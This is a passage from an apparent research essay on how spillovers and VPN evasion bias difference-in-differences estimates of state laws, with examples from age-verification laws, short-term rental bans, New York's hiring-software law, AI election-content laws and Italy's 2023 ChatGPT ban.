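cost of separate versions + expected cost of misplacing customers + goodwill gained elsewhere > cost of extending the rule to everyone else

A firm "misplaces" a customer when it treats someone the rule protects as if they lived in another state. The expected cost of misplacing customers depends on how well the firm can locate people and on the penalty for a mistake. This cost was probably very large for Clearview, but it was small for Google's cameras.

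The right-hand side grows with the number of customers who live outside the states with the rule, so it shrinks whenever another state adopts the rule. In an invented example, a firm has 10 million customers, the rule costs it 10 cents per customer a year in lost business, and the terms on the left add up to $500,000 a year.

| Customers in states with the rule | Customers elsewhere | Cost of extending the rule | Firm's choice |
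|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 million | $900,000 | Separate versions |
| 4 million | 6 million | $600,000 | Separate versions |
| 6 million | 4 million | $400,000 | One version everywhere |

While only a few states have the rule, the other states are unaffected and can serve as controls. Then one more state adopts it, and the firm applies the rule to all its customers at once. A researcher who found no spillover from the early laws would be wrong to assume that later ones will have none. The same arithmetic suggests that firms are more likely to apply a rule nationwide if it comes from California, which has many customers, than if it comes from Colorado.

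### Which AI duties stay inside a state

Frontier developers can hardly limit most of their new duties to one state. A published safety plan and a better-tested model reach every state, and the Illinois audits will examine a developer's practices as a whole. A developer could still avoid a state's rule by withdrawing its model from that state, as Google did with face recognition. Researchers could then clearly compare states with and without the model, but this would show the effect of losing the product rather than the effect of a safety plan.

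Firms can more easily limit duties toward individual people to one state. The explanations and human reviews that Colorado will require resemble the right to erasure, and most American sites that offered that right to Europeans did not extend it to Americans. Employers and lenders also usually know where an applicant lives. Comparisons between states are therefore most likely to show the effects of rules like these.

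Chatbot operators may apply some rules everywhere and others only where required. An operator could show its "not human" notice only in certain states, but the notice costs about as little as an opt-out link, and most sites that had the link showed it everywhere. Strict age checks drive some customers away, so an operator has more reason to limit them to the states that require them. One chatbot law can contain both duties, so a comparison between states could show its effect on teenagers' use but not its effect on notices.

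Minnesota's ban on nudification tools could lead a provider to switch the feature off only for Minnesotans or for everyone. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. If courts hold providers responsible for Minnesotans who hide their location, a few such users could cost a provider more than the feature earns in the rest of the country.

Researchers can find out whether firms apply one state's rule everywhere by checking the same product from several states before and after the rule starts, as Tran and colleagues did using a VPN. They have less than four weeks left to do the first check for the four states whose rules begin on 1 January 2027.

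## Platform laws: users who get around a state's rule

A firm that follows a rule only in the states that have it must work out which state each user is in, and users can mislead it. State laws on adult websites offer good evidence on how often users do this.

Louisiana's age-verification law for pornographic websites, the first of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 other states have followed. A typical law covers websites where at least a third of the content is pornographic and makes them check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for a government ID. Pornhub, the biggest of these sites, blocks all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of the states with such laws. Its largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, carried on as before.

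Pornhub uses a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to judge where the visitor is. A VPN replaces that address with the address of one of its own servers, so someone in Dallas can appear to be in Chicago or Amsterdam.

### One small comparison per state

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records for about 550,000 American internet users from 2022 to 2024. The records come from Comscore, a measurement company whose panelists install software that logs the websites they visit. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's home area, so a visit through a VPN still counts toward the right state. Of the 25 states with laws, 15 were affected early enough to study.

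Because the states acted on different dates, Brown and colleagues used a stacked difference-in-differences, which builds a separate comparison for each state and then combines them. For Kansas, which Pornhub blocked on 28 June 2024, they tracked devices from 16 weeks before that date to eight weeks after it, and compared them with devices in states where Pornhub stayed open throughout that period. The comparison states include New York and Alabama, which lost Pornhub only in late September. They exclude Texas, which lost it in March, and Kentucky, which lost it 12 days after Kansas.

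They do the same for the other 14 states, stack the 15 data sets and run one regression. It compares each device with itself before the block, and with the comparison devices in the same week of the same data set. This avoids the flaw in the older regressions, which used states that already had the rule as comparisons for states that adopted it later.

Brown and colleagues date each event from when Pornhub blocked access in the state rather than from when the law took effect, except in Louisiana, which Pornhub didn't block. The Texas law took effect in September 2023, but Pornhub blocked access there six months later, after the attorney general sued its owner. In Indiana, Pornhub blocked access just before a federal court suspended the law, and the researchers found no sign that it restored access during the suspension.

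Before the blocks, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. This is how that time had changed by the second month (the figures for the two "other" groups follow by subtraction):

| Sites | Minutes a week before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 |
| Other sites that restricted access | 0.99 | −0.22 |
| XVideos | 0.97 | +0.32 |
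| XNXX | 0.78 | +0.16 |
| Other sites that ignored the law | 0.54 | +0.02 |
| All 25 | 4.68 | −0.49 |

Before the blocks, nearly half of the time people spent on adult sites already went to sites that ignored the law. The other 2.39 minutes went to sites that restricted access, and time there fell by only 0.98 minutes. Half of that time moved to sites that ignored the law, and half was no longer spent on adult sites. Brown and colleagues attribute the 1.41 minutes that remained on the restricted sites to VPNs. So of every 100 hours spent on adult sites before the blocks, about 50 stayed at sites that ignored the law, 30 continued on restricted sites through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law, and 10 were no longer spent on adult sites.

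### Were all 30 hours VPN use?

Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN. The 30 hours are a remainder, so they include anything else that kept people on the restricted sites. Going by the table, only about 14 of the 30 hours were on Pornhub. The other 16 were on smaller sites, where time fell by 22%, compared with 54% on Pornhub.

Some sites complied by checking ages and letting adults in, so an adult who showed an ID there counts as having evaded the law. Brown and colleagues think this hardly matters because Pornhub accounts for the vast majority of time on the restricted sites, but its share in their figures is 59% (1.40 of 2.39 minutes). To decide which sites had complied, they also relied partly on what visitors could open in May 2026, 17 months after their data end. If a site ignored the laws until the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025, its ordinary visitors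 in 2024 would look like VPN users.

The Pornhub figure is more reliable but still imperfect. Louisiana is one of the 15 states, and Pornhub stayed open there to visitors who verified their age. In the other 14, some people will have opened the page announcing the block and left. VPNs probably accounted for between the low teens and 30 percent of the hours.

### A spillover that never happened

Many sources of web-traffic data locate people by IP address, so they record a VPN user wherever the VPN's server is. Suppose a state with the law and each comparison state start with 100 hours of viewing, 30 of the hours in the state with the law move to VPNs, and nobody in the comparison states changes their behavior.

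| How the data place people | State with the law | Each comparison state | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By home | 100 → 90 | 100 → 100 | −10 |
| By IP address, with VPN servers abroad | 100 → 60 | 100 → 100 | −40 |
| By IP address, with servers spread evenly over ten comparison states | 100 → 60 | 100 → 103 | −43 |
| By IP address, with every server in the only comparison state | 100 → 60 | 100 → 130 | −70 |

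In the second row, the 30 VPN hours drop out of the state's figures along with the 10 hours that really stopped, so the law looks four times as effective as it was. If there were only 14 VPN hours, the estimate would be −24, still more than double the true effect.

The last two rows add a false spillover, which the comparison subtracts as it would a real one. The error can be large when a big state's VPN traffic goes through a small one. If a tenth of the 30 hours pass through servers in a state a fifth the size, recorded viewing there rises by 15%. A synthetic control that gave the smaller state a weight of 0.3 would overstate the law's effect by 4.5 points for that reason alone.

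### What Google searches showed

Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity in each state from 0 to 100, also locates people by IP address. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), later published as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues used it to compare states before and after their laws. They publicly registered their predictions in May 2023, when only Louisiana and Utah had laws in force, but later changed parts of the plan and cut the list of search terms to four.

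The study uses a variant of synthetic control. It estimates the changes in searches that many states share and how strongly each adopting state followed them before its law, then projects that state's searches forward. It doesn't require donor states' weights to be positive and add up to one. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than projected, while searches were 48.1% higher for XVideos, 23.6% higher for "VPN" and 4.3% higher for "porn".

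Lang and colleagues also ran 3,200 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as the start date and the statistical method. The predicted direction held in at least 98% of versions for three of the four terms and in 80.9% for "VPN". All the exceptions dated the treatment from the day a legislature passed the law, when nothing had yet changed for users.

The search figures look more dramatic than the Comscore ones, partly because they cover fewer sites. Pornhub used to attract about three times as many searches as XVideos, so a 51% fall for Pornhub and a 48.1% rise for XVideos mean that searches for the two together fell by about 26%. In the Comscore panel, time on the same two sites fell by 19%, and time on all adult sites fell by only 8%. The gap between 26% and 19% is in the direction that VPN traffic would produce, but searches and minutes are different measures, and the two sites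 were much closer in size in the panel.

Searches for "VPN" are also a poor measure of VPN use. Someone who already has a VPN doesn't need to search for one, and someone who installs one may search once and use it for years. *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford 2025) analyzed the same kind of data. The Phoenix Center, the think tank that published it, reports that these searches jumped by 47% in the first week and stayed high for about 20 weeks. In Louisiana, where adults could still reach Pornhub by verifying their age, Lang and colleagues found a smaller rise that faded quickly. That suggests blocking everyone drives more people to VPNs than checking ages does, though the evidence comes from only one state.

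Brown and colleagues describe two other studies of the laws. Agarwal and co-authors (2026) compared visits to 24 adult sites from five states with laws and ten without. They found that visits fell overall and shifted toward sites that ignored the laws. If their traffic data locate visitors by IP address, part of the overall fall reflects people using VPNs. Spencer (2025) found that Google searches shifted between sites in a similar way.

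Lang and colleagues warn that the no-interference assumption may fail if people in control states, especially near the border, change their searches when a nearby state passes a law. VPN traffic is a separate problem unrelated to distance, because the VPN company decides where its servers are.

### What a home address doesn't fix

Filing each device under its owner's home keeps VPN visits in the right state, but it doesn't capture everything people do.

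Comscore's software doesn't record private browsing, such as Chrome's Incognito mode. Private browsing doesn't get users around a block, because it doesn't hide their location from Pornhub. But if a law makes people more secretive and they switch to private windows, their viewing drops out of the data and looks as if it stopped. Brown and colleagues checked for this indirectly and found no rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy. That is reassuring, although DuckDuckGo use is only a rough measure of private browsing.

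Comscore's home areas are media markets, some of which cross state lines. Brown and colleagues assign each market to the state where most of its people live. If 60% of a market's people lived in Missouri and 40% in Kansas, all its devices would count as Missouri's. Missouri had no law until late 2025, so Kansans who had lost Pornhub would be in the comparison group, which would make the estimated effect too small. They repeated the analysis with only markets that had more than 80% of their people in one state, which removed about 12% of the devices. The fall in Pornhub time grew from 0.76 to 0.82 minutes, and the fall in total time hardly changed, so the error seems minor here.

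The panel is also mostly computers (87% of devices), while Pornhub says that about 92% of its American visits come from phones and tablets. The split between the four responses could differ on phones. The panel tracks devices, so someone who switches from a monitored laptop to an unmonitored phone would appear to have given up adult sites.

### Age checks where no law requires them

Some of the laws' effects on other states are real. For *Papers, Please*, Georgia Tech researchers visited a million popular websites from Texas, Georgia and New York and looked for the code of 30 companies that sell age checks. As of August 2025, they found it on more than 1,500 sites when visiting from either Texas or Georgia, which require checks, and on more than 500 when visiting from New York, which didn't.

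Subtracting the number of sites that ran checks in New York from the number in Texas would therefore miss about a third of the Texas total. Most of the New York sites appeared to be covered by other states' laws, so nationwide compliance is a plausible explanation, although some may have been following rules abroad. The sites that ran checks in New York were a small part of the market, and Pornhub's block stops at the state line, so this spillover probably had little effect on the Comscore estimates.

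As with privacy rules, compliance looks higher when measured by use than by number of sites. Among sites that label themselves as adult, fewer than 15% ran a detectable age check in Texas or Georgia. In the Comscore data, sites that restricted access accounted for half of the time spent on the top 25 sites.

### When the activity really moves

Guests who can't find a room in a regulated city go elsewhere, whereas VPN users only appear to change states. In 2023 New York City banned nearly all short-term rentals, such as those booked through Airbnb. According to Skift's *Airbnb Defacto Ban in NYC Spurs 'Staggering' Gains in New Jersey* (2024), the data company AirDNA put demand growth for that December at −46.1% in the city and +53.7% in Jersey City and Newark, across the river in New Jersey. Washington Examiner's *New Jersey cashes in on New York forcing residents to check out* reports a rise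 of 84% in Jersey City in the year to February 2024.

A researcher who used Jersey City and Newark as the control would estimate the law's effect as −46.1 − 53.7 = −99.8 percentage points, as if it had eliminated almost the whole market. But the percentages exaggerate how much moved to New Jersey. If New Jersey's market were a tenth the size of New York City's (an invented figure), a 53.7% rise there would replace only about 12% of what New York lost.

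Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2025), in *How do short-term rental regulations affect market outcomes?*, studied a milder rule in San Francisco. From September 2017 hosts had to register with the city, and in January 2018 Airbnb removed almost 5,000 unregistered listings, nearly half the total. Nights booked fell by 22% to 31% relative to nine other cities in the same metropolitan area, including Oakland and San Jose. The researchers estimated the total loss at 27,182 nights a month.

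Some of those guests could have stayed in Oakland. Suppose a quarter of the lost nights moved to the nine comparison cities, and those cities together had as many listings as San Francisco. For every 100 nights San Francisco lost, the comparison cities would gain 25, so the estimated loss would be 125. San Francisco's true loss would then be about 21,700 nights a month, and the whole area's about 16,300.

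The bias would go the other way for prices. Bibler and colleagues found that booking prices in San Francisco rose 3.3% relative to the other cities. If displaced guests also pushed up prices in Oakland, San Francisco's true rise was larger.

Other researchers compare places that are farther apart. Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024) found in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* that active Airbnb listings in Chicago fell by 16.4% in the two years after a new ordinance, compared with three control cities. Bibler and colleagues identify the control cities as Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles. Few people who wanted a room in Chicago will have booked one in Boston instead, but tourism in Boston may follow its own trend. Distant cities can also have their own rules. In Los Angeles County, 18 of the 88 cities have severely restricted short-term rentals.

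Koster, van Ommeren and Volkhausen, in *Short-Term Rentals and the Housing Market*, compared homes on either side of those 18 cities' borders and found that the restrictions cut listings by 50%. The comparison is convincing because homes just across a border are alike in most ways, but those homes are also where a displaced guest would look first. In the extreme case, if each side started with 100 listings, the regulated side could lose 33 and the other side gain 33, leaving 67 and 133. The gap would also be 50%, although the rule had cut listings on the regulated side by a third and left the total unchanged.

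The riskiest controls for rentals are nearby places, but for online services they are the states with the VPN servers, which may be on the other side of the country.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot laws share some of these problems. If a researcher studies only the best-known companion apps, users who move to smaller apps will look as though they have quit. Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, while total time on adult sites fell by 8%. A researcher studying a chatbot law therefore needs data on the apps that ignore it and on where users live. Operators could supply usage by billing address for paying customers, but many teenagers use free accounts, so researchers would probably need surveys or panels to cover them.

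The 30 hours are a poor guide to how many people will evade chatbot laws. Anyone can watch videos on Pornhub without an account, so a VPN gets them in at once. Companion chatbots usually save a user's past conversations in an account, and an operator could attach the user's state or age to it. A VPN wouldn't get around that, but a false birthday or a parent's account might.

Pornhub's block also gave every adult in the state a reason to use a VPN, while most chatbot laws don't restrict adults or only require that they see a notice. Mainly minors have a reason to evade these laws, and Comscore has no data on minors' devices. Brown and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect evidence, which conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But use fell more on computers in households with children than on computers in other households.

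Other evidence on minors is just as mixed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) reports that VPN use among adults has risen significantly in some places with age checks, but finds no evidence of a similar rise among children. Bursztyn and co-authors (2026), whom Brown and colleagues cite, found that Australian teenagers report using VPNs to get around the country's social media restrictions.

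The rate at which users get around a state's rule may change after 2027 as more states pass laws. If an operator starts checking ages in every state, a teenager in Denver can no longer avoid the check by appearing to be in Kansas and would have to appear to be abroad.

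## Automation and AI rules: the studies so far

Teenagers may need a VPN or a false birthday to get around a chatbot law, but employers can often avoid a rule on hiring software just by deciding that it doesn't cover the software they use. New York City's Local Law 144 leaves that decision to employers, which makes the law's effect very hard to measure.

The law has applied since July 2023 to software that screens job applicants or helps choose whom to promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants about the software. But the law covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other evidence.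 The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same program in the same city.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for these audits and notices in late 2023, as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
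| With no job open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 5% posted an audit, but the other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software wasn't covered, or might have sent its notices by email. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

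One employer replied that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York City jobs because of the law. The law probably changed hiring more at this employer than at the firms that posted audits, but a researcher who searched only for audits would count it among the firms that had done nothing.

The city's consumer protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found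 at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If it now enforces the law more strictly, July 2023 may be the wrong start date for measuring the law's effect, as the official dates were for Colorado's AI act.

### What low compliance does to an estimate

Suppose a rule makes the employers that follow it 20 percentage points less likely to screen applicants with AI, and other employers don't change. The average effect in the regulated place is then 20 points multiplied by the share of employers that follow the rule. If a third of that effect also reaches the comparison places, as under nationwide compliance in the hiring example, the estimate shrinks further.

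| Share of employers that follow the rule | Effect on the average | Estimate if a third spills over |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −20 points | −13.3 points |
| 50% | −10 points | −6.7 points |
| 5% | −1 point | −0.7 points |

Surveys would rarely detect the effect in the last row. If around 45% of employers use AI, surveying 1,000 employers in each group before the rule and another 1,000 after it gives a difference-in-differences estimate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 40,000 employers in each group in each period.

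Researchers often deal with partial compliance by dividing the average effect by the share that complied, to estimate the effect on those that did. If the average falls by 1 point and 5% comply, the estimated fall among those that complied is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 points. The method needs a reliable compliance rate and assumes that the law changed nobody else. Local Law 144 meets neither condition. The 18 employers that posted audits could be half of those the law covers or a twentieth, and the employer that dropped its software for New York jobs changed its hiring without posting an audit.

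The audits can't show whether hiring became fairer either. An auditor divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them, and one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. More basically, a comparison would need ratios from before July 2023, when employers had no duty to publish them, and from other cities, where employers still have none.

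Even with better data, the law might affect other cities too. Most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor. The law doesn't cover vendors, but five had published audits of their own within a month of it taking effect. If an audit leads a vendor to fix its software for everyone, applicants in Chicago benefit too. The notices are much easier to limit to New York.

New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders more research on how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees. A survey of only New York workers would describe those effects but wouldn't show what Local Law 144 had changed.

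### State laws on AI in election campaigns

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, come closer to a standard comparison between states. They identified 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025, and collected what they could of the candidates' websites, X posts and emails. They used detection software to score how much of each candidate's material AI had produced, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The typical average score in 2024 was about 0.06.

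Twenty-six states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban certain AI-generated election content or require a label on it. Nearly all target only "materially deceptive" content, and many apply only in the last few months before an election. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied whether the laws had changed campaigning more generally.

The study used a regression with state and year fixed effects, which control for each state's permanent characteristics and for national changes in each year. The regression estimates whether a state's candidates used less AI after its law than before, relative to candidates elsewhere. Baker and colleagues warn about this single-regression form of difference-in-differences when states adopt laws at different dates.

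| Candidates | Number | Difference in AI score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the overall result as no association, but the interval is so wide that the data are consistent with the laws halving AI content or raising it by about 60%. For example, if candidates in states with laws scored 0.06, they would have scored about 0.12 without the laws at one end of the interval and about 0.04 at the other.

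The federal estimate is statistically significant but surprisingly large. US House candidates scored 0.062 on average in 2024, so a fall of 0.035 would mean that the laws had removed more than a third of detectable AI content. Narrow laws against deceptive material are unlikely to have done that, because most AI content in campaigns is ordinary text and pictures.

The estimates have the opposite sign in a separate regression, where candidates scored 0.003 higher in states that require labels and 0.009 higher in states with bans. That regression partly compares different states with one another, so it would also reflect any tendency of legislatures to act because AI was already common in their states' campaigns. Only two states, Texas and Minnesota, have bans, so the 0.009 mostly reflects what is unusual about those two. Gueorguieva and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the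 laws changed what candidates did.

### How few candidates decide the federal result

Because the regression includes state fixed effects, a state's data help estimate the effect of its law only if the state had candidates both before and after the law began. Fourteen states did, counting candidates for all offices. Far fewer did counting only federal candidates, because 938 of the 956 on the researchers' list ran in 2024, and the other 18 ran in nine special elections for the House.

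Utah seems to be the only state with federal candidates before and after its law, and its "before" group is two people. The three special elections in 2023 were in Utah, Virginia and Rhode Island. Utah passed its law in March 2024, Rhode Island passed its law only in 2025, and Virginia isn't among the 26 states with laws. The six special elections in 2025 were in states whose status hadn't changed since the 2024 election.

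That would explain an odd result among the robustness checks. The researchers had two ways of marking which candidates a law covered, and these differed on only 0.2% of rows, or about 14 of roughly 7,200 candidates. Yet switching from one to the other changed the federal estimate from −0.035 to −0.063. The narrow confidence intervals don't show that the estimates are precise, because the usual standard errors are much too small when only one or two states change their laws.

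The scores have problems too:

- The researchers had no usable material for about 45% of candidates and left them out.
- They collected most websites long after the election and couldn't date the text. A page they attribute to a 2023 campaign may include text from after the state's law.
- They tested the image detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-generated. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI pictures and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170, or 10%. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign pictures on X, so false alarms alone could produce a figure of that size.

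Detection errors probably don't favor either group of states, but they make a small effect harder to see.

The amount of AI content is also an odd measure of the effect of most of these laws, because a candidate can comply with a labeling law by adding a label and using as much AI as before. The researchers checked 505 posts on X with images that the detector had flagged and found no labels. They found only one across all the campaign websites. This doesn't show that candidates broke the law, since few of the images may have been deceptive in the legal sense. As with hiring software in New York, an outsider can't tell who had to comply.

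### Campaigns in states without a law

Spillovers are a smaller worry here than too little data, but they could matter in later studies. Campaigns hire consultants and designers who work in many states, and Gueorguieva and colleagues note that candidates may not know when these contractors use AI. Some of the websites in their study came from shared platforms such as Campaign Partner and Tech for Campaigns.

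Suppose the laws lead campaigns in regulated states to cut their scores by 0.02, and half the campaigns in each state use national vendors that make the same cut for every client. The average score falls by 0.02 in regulated states and by 0.01 in the others, so the estimate is −0.01, half the total effect.

National party committees could have a similar influence, probably strongest in races for Congress. If they told all their candidates to avoid unlabeled AI images, the estimate for federal candidates should be closest to zero. Instead, it is the only one clearly different from zero, which is another reason to suspect that it reflects a handful of candidates rather than the laws.

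Voters in every state can read a candidate's posts on X. This doesn't bias estimates of how the laws affect what candidates post, because each candidate runs in one state. Candidates also can't use a VPN to avoid a law, since everyone knows where they are running. But posts crossing state lines would bias estimates of the laws' effect on trust in elections. The researchers list such a law in Michigan but not in Ohio. Ohio voters still see Michigan candidates' posts, so comparing voters in the two states would understate any effect of the Michigan law.

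The number of states without a law, which a study needs for comparison, is also shrinking. By the researchers' dates, 4 states had a law at the end of 2023, 20 by the November 2024 election and 26 by the end of 2025. A study comparing 2024 with the 2026 midterms would have far more federal candidates, but it couldn't compare the 20 early adopters before and after their laws, because they already had them in 2024. It would have to compare the six states that adopted laws in 2025, and any that followed, with at most 24 others. Earlier elections wouldn't provide a useful baseline for the early adopters, because campaigns had little generative AI to use before 2023.

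### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The episode is close to ideal for researchers because almost nobody had time to prepare, the rule began and ended on known dates, and people in neighboring countries could still use ChatGPT.

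Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT began and the four after.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on output overall. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the ban raised that share among Italians by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the share rose by 1.9 points, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and that novices struggled to notice the mistakes. Experienced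 users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests) during the ban.

The study estimated ten outcomes for four groups of users, so a few of the 40 results would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the rise in accepted changes among less experienced users was still highly significant, while the p-value for the 1.9-point rise in output was 0.18.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. It was released while the ban was still in force and used hourly data on just over 8,000 professional users. The 2024 paper replaces it and has a much larger sample, so it deserves more weight. Both versions studied the same ban, which had a clear start date, but the result went from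 a large drop to roughly no effect, with gains for novices, when the sample and measures changed.

One problem is that only Italy had the ban. The standard errors treat users as independent, but anything else that happened in Italy that week would have affected all the Italian users at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for this by pretending that the ban had begun a week earlier, and by repeating the analysis for the week before Easter 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern. Another test would be to check whether the effect disappeared when ChatGPT returned, as it should if losing ChatGPT caused it. They couldn't do this because their data stop on 6 April, before Easter and before the ban ended.

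### How Italians got around the ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches in Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day after Italy's ChatGPT ban began, the Italian search index for VPNs was 52.2 points above its estimated level without the ban, and over that week it averaged 20.6 points above. The Tor network also hides users' locations by passing their traffic through other computers. The number of Italians connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

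These figures show that people tried to evade the ban but not how many succeeded. Searches for VPNs are a poor measure of how many people use one, as the age-verification research showed, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers. Programmers could keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, without evading the ban.

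The study located GitHub users by the location they listed on their profiles, so an Italian who used a VPN still counted as Italian. VPN use therefore didn't create a false spillover in the comparison countries, but the effect of actually losing ChatGPT was probably larger than the study's estimates.

Real spillovers could have come through shared projects. In one check, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with foreigners working on the same projects, which rules out differences between projects as an explanation. Experienced Italians became about 20% less likely than their peers to do productive work on a given project on a given day. But people on the same project affect one another's work, so a closer match between the two groups may also mean more interference between them. Suppose an Italian and a French programmer each close ten issues a week. Without ChatGPT, the Italian closes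 eight, and the French programmer takes on the other two and closes twelve. The estimated effect is −4, although the Italian lost only two and the project lost nothing. If the French programmer had instead been waiting for the Italian's code, both would have slowed down and the estimate would have been too small.

A study of financial analysts has the same difficulty. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-generated text, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts did. Both groups were following the same company news, but if foreign analysts issued more forecasts because the Italians were issuing fewer, the gap would overstate what the Italians lost.

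The working-paper version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened during the ban, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares were worth. In a summary of the working paper under the same title, the asset manager Mirova reports that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% on the stock market.

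The 8.7% loss in these firms' value can hardly be explained by four weeks without a chatbot that many people could still reach. Investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter rules to follow. As with venture deals after the GDPR, the estimate is too small if investors also grew wary of other countries, and too large if they moved their money there. Share prices are also less useful for studying American state laws, because most listed companies sell in many states but have only one share price.

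The Italian evidence is mostly about the effects of losing access to ChatGPT. OpenAI could block it in Italy without changing it in neighboring countries, so the comparison countries were largely unaffected. If OpenAI had instead met the authority's demands by changing ChatGPT for all Europeans, comparing Italy with France would have missed the effect.

### Investment, hiring and adoption

The state laws most likely to affect how businesses hire or invest have barely taken effect. *Prepare for the State AI Regulatory Bonanza* (2026), from the CHRO Association, a group of human-resources executives, notes that several workplace AI laws that states passed in 2026 don't start until 2027. Researchers can't yet study the effects of those laws, and they have only a few months of data on the ones already in force.

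Comparing the number of AI laws in each state with investment or AI adoption would be misleading. The UC Davis researchers report in *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* that Texas, Maryland and Georgia have passed the most AI laws over the past five years, 43 in total, while California isn't in the top ten. Judged by that count, California would be a lightly regulated state despite its law on frontier developers.

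Funding and economic development is one of the most common subjects of these laws, so many of them aren't restrictions. It is especially common in states that Democrats control, while Republican and politically split states concentrate more on product safety. If investment rose in states with more AI laws, subsidies could be the reason, and they might have drawn that investment from other states, as research tax credits seem to have done.

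Using a summary to classify the laws is also risky. The CHRO Association, for example, still lists Colorado among the places that require audits and regular testing for bias, even though the state has rewritten its act.

Some of the new laws also create the data that a researcher would want to use. Connecticut's new mass-layoff notices, for example, will provide a count of layoffs that firms attribute to AI, but there will be no matching count for Ohio, because employers in most other states don't have to report AI's role. To find out whether the disclosure rule changed anything, researchers need an outcome that every state records the same way, such as the total number of workers in mass layoffs, which federal law already requires large employers to report.

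## Statistical methods that allow for spillovers

If Connecticut's disclosure rule changes how national firms cut jobs, Ohio's mass layoff figures change too, so Ohio is not an unaffected control even if every state counts layoffs the same way. Several methods still compare states but try to correct for these spillovers. They all need information that the outcome data can't provide, usually a list of the states the rule could have affected.

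### Dropping nearby places, or measuring them

The simplest correction is to leave out the unregulated places that the rule may have affected and compare the regulated places with the remaining unregulated ones. Butts proves that this gives the total effect if spillovers stop at some distance that the researcher can name, some unregulated places lie beyond it, and those places share the regulated places' underlying trend. The researcher doesn't need to know how the effect spreads within that distance.

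A study's result can depend on which places it uses for comparison. Two studies of federal Empowerment Zones, which gave tax breaks to businesses in poor neighborhoods, reached different conclusions about whether the zones reduced poverty. One compared the zones with neighborhoods that had applied and been rejected, which were usually far away, and found a large fall in poverty. The other used neighborhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone and found almost no fall. Butts points out that both results make sense if poverty also fell just outside the zones.

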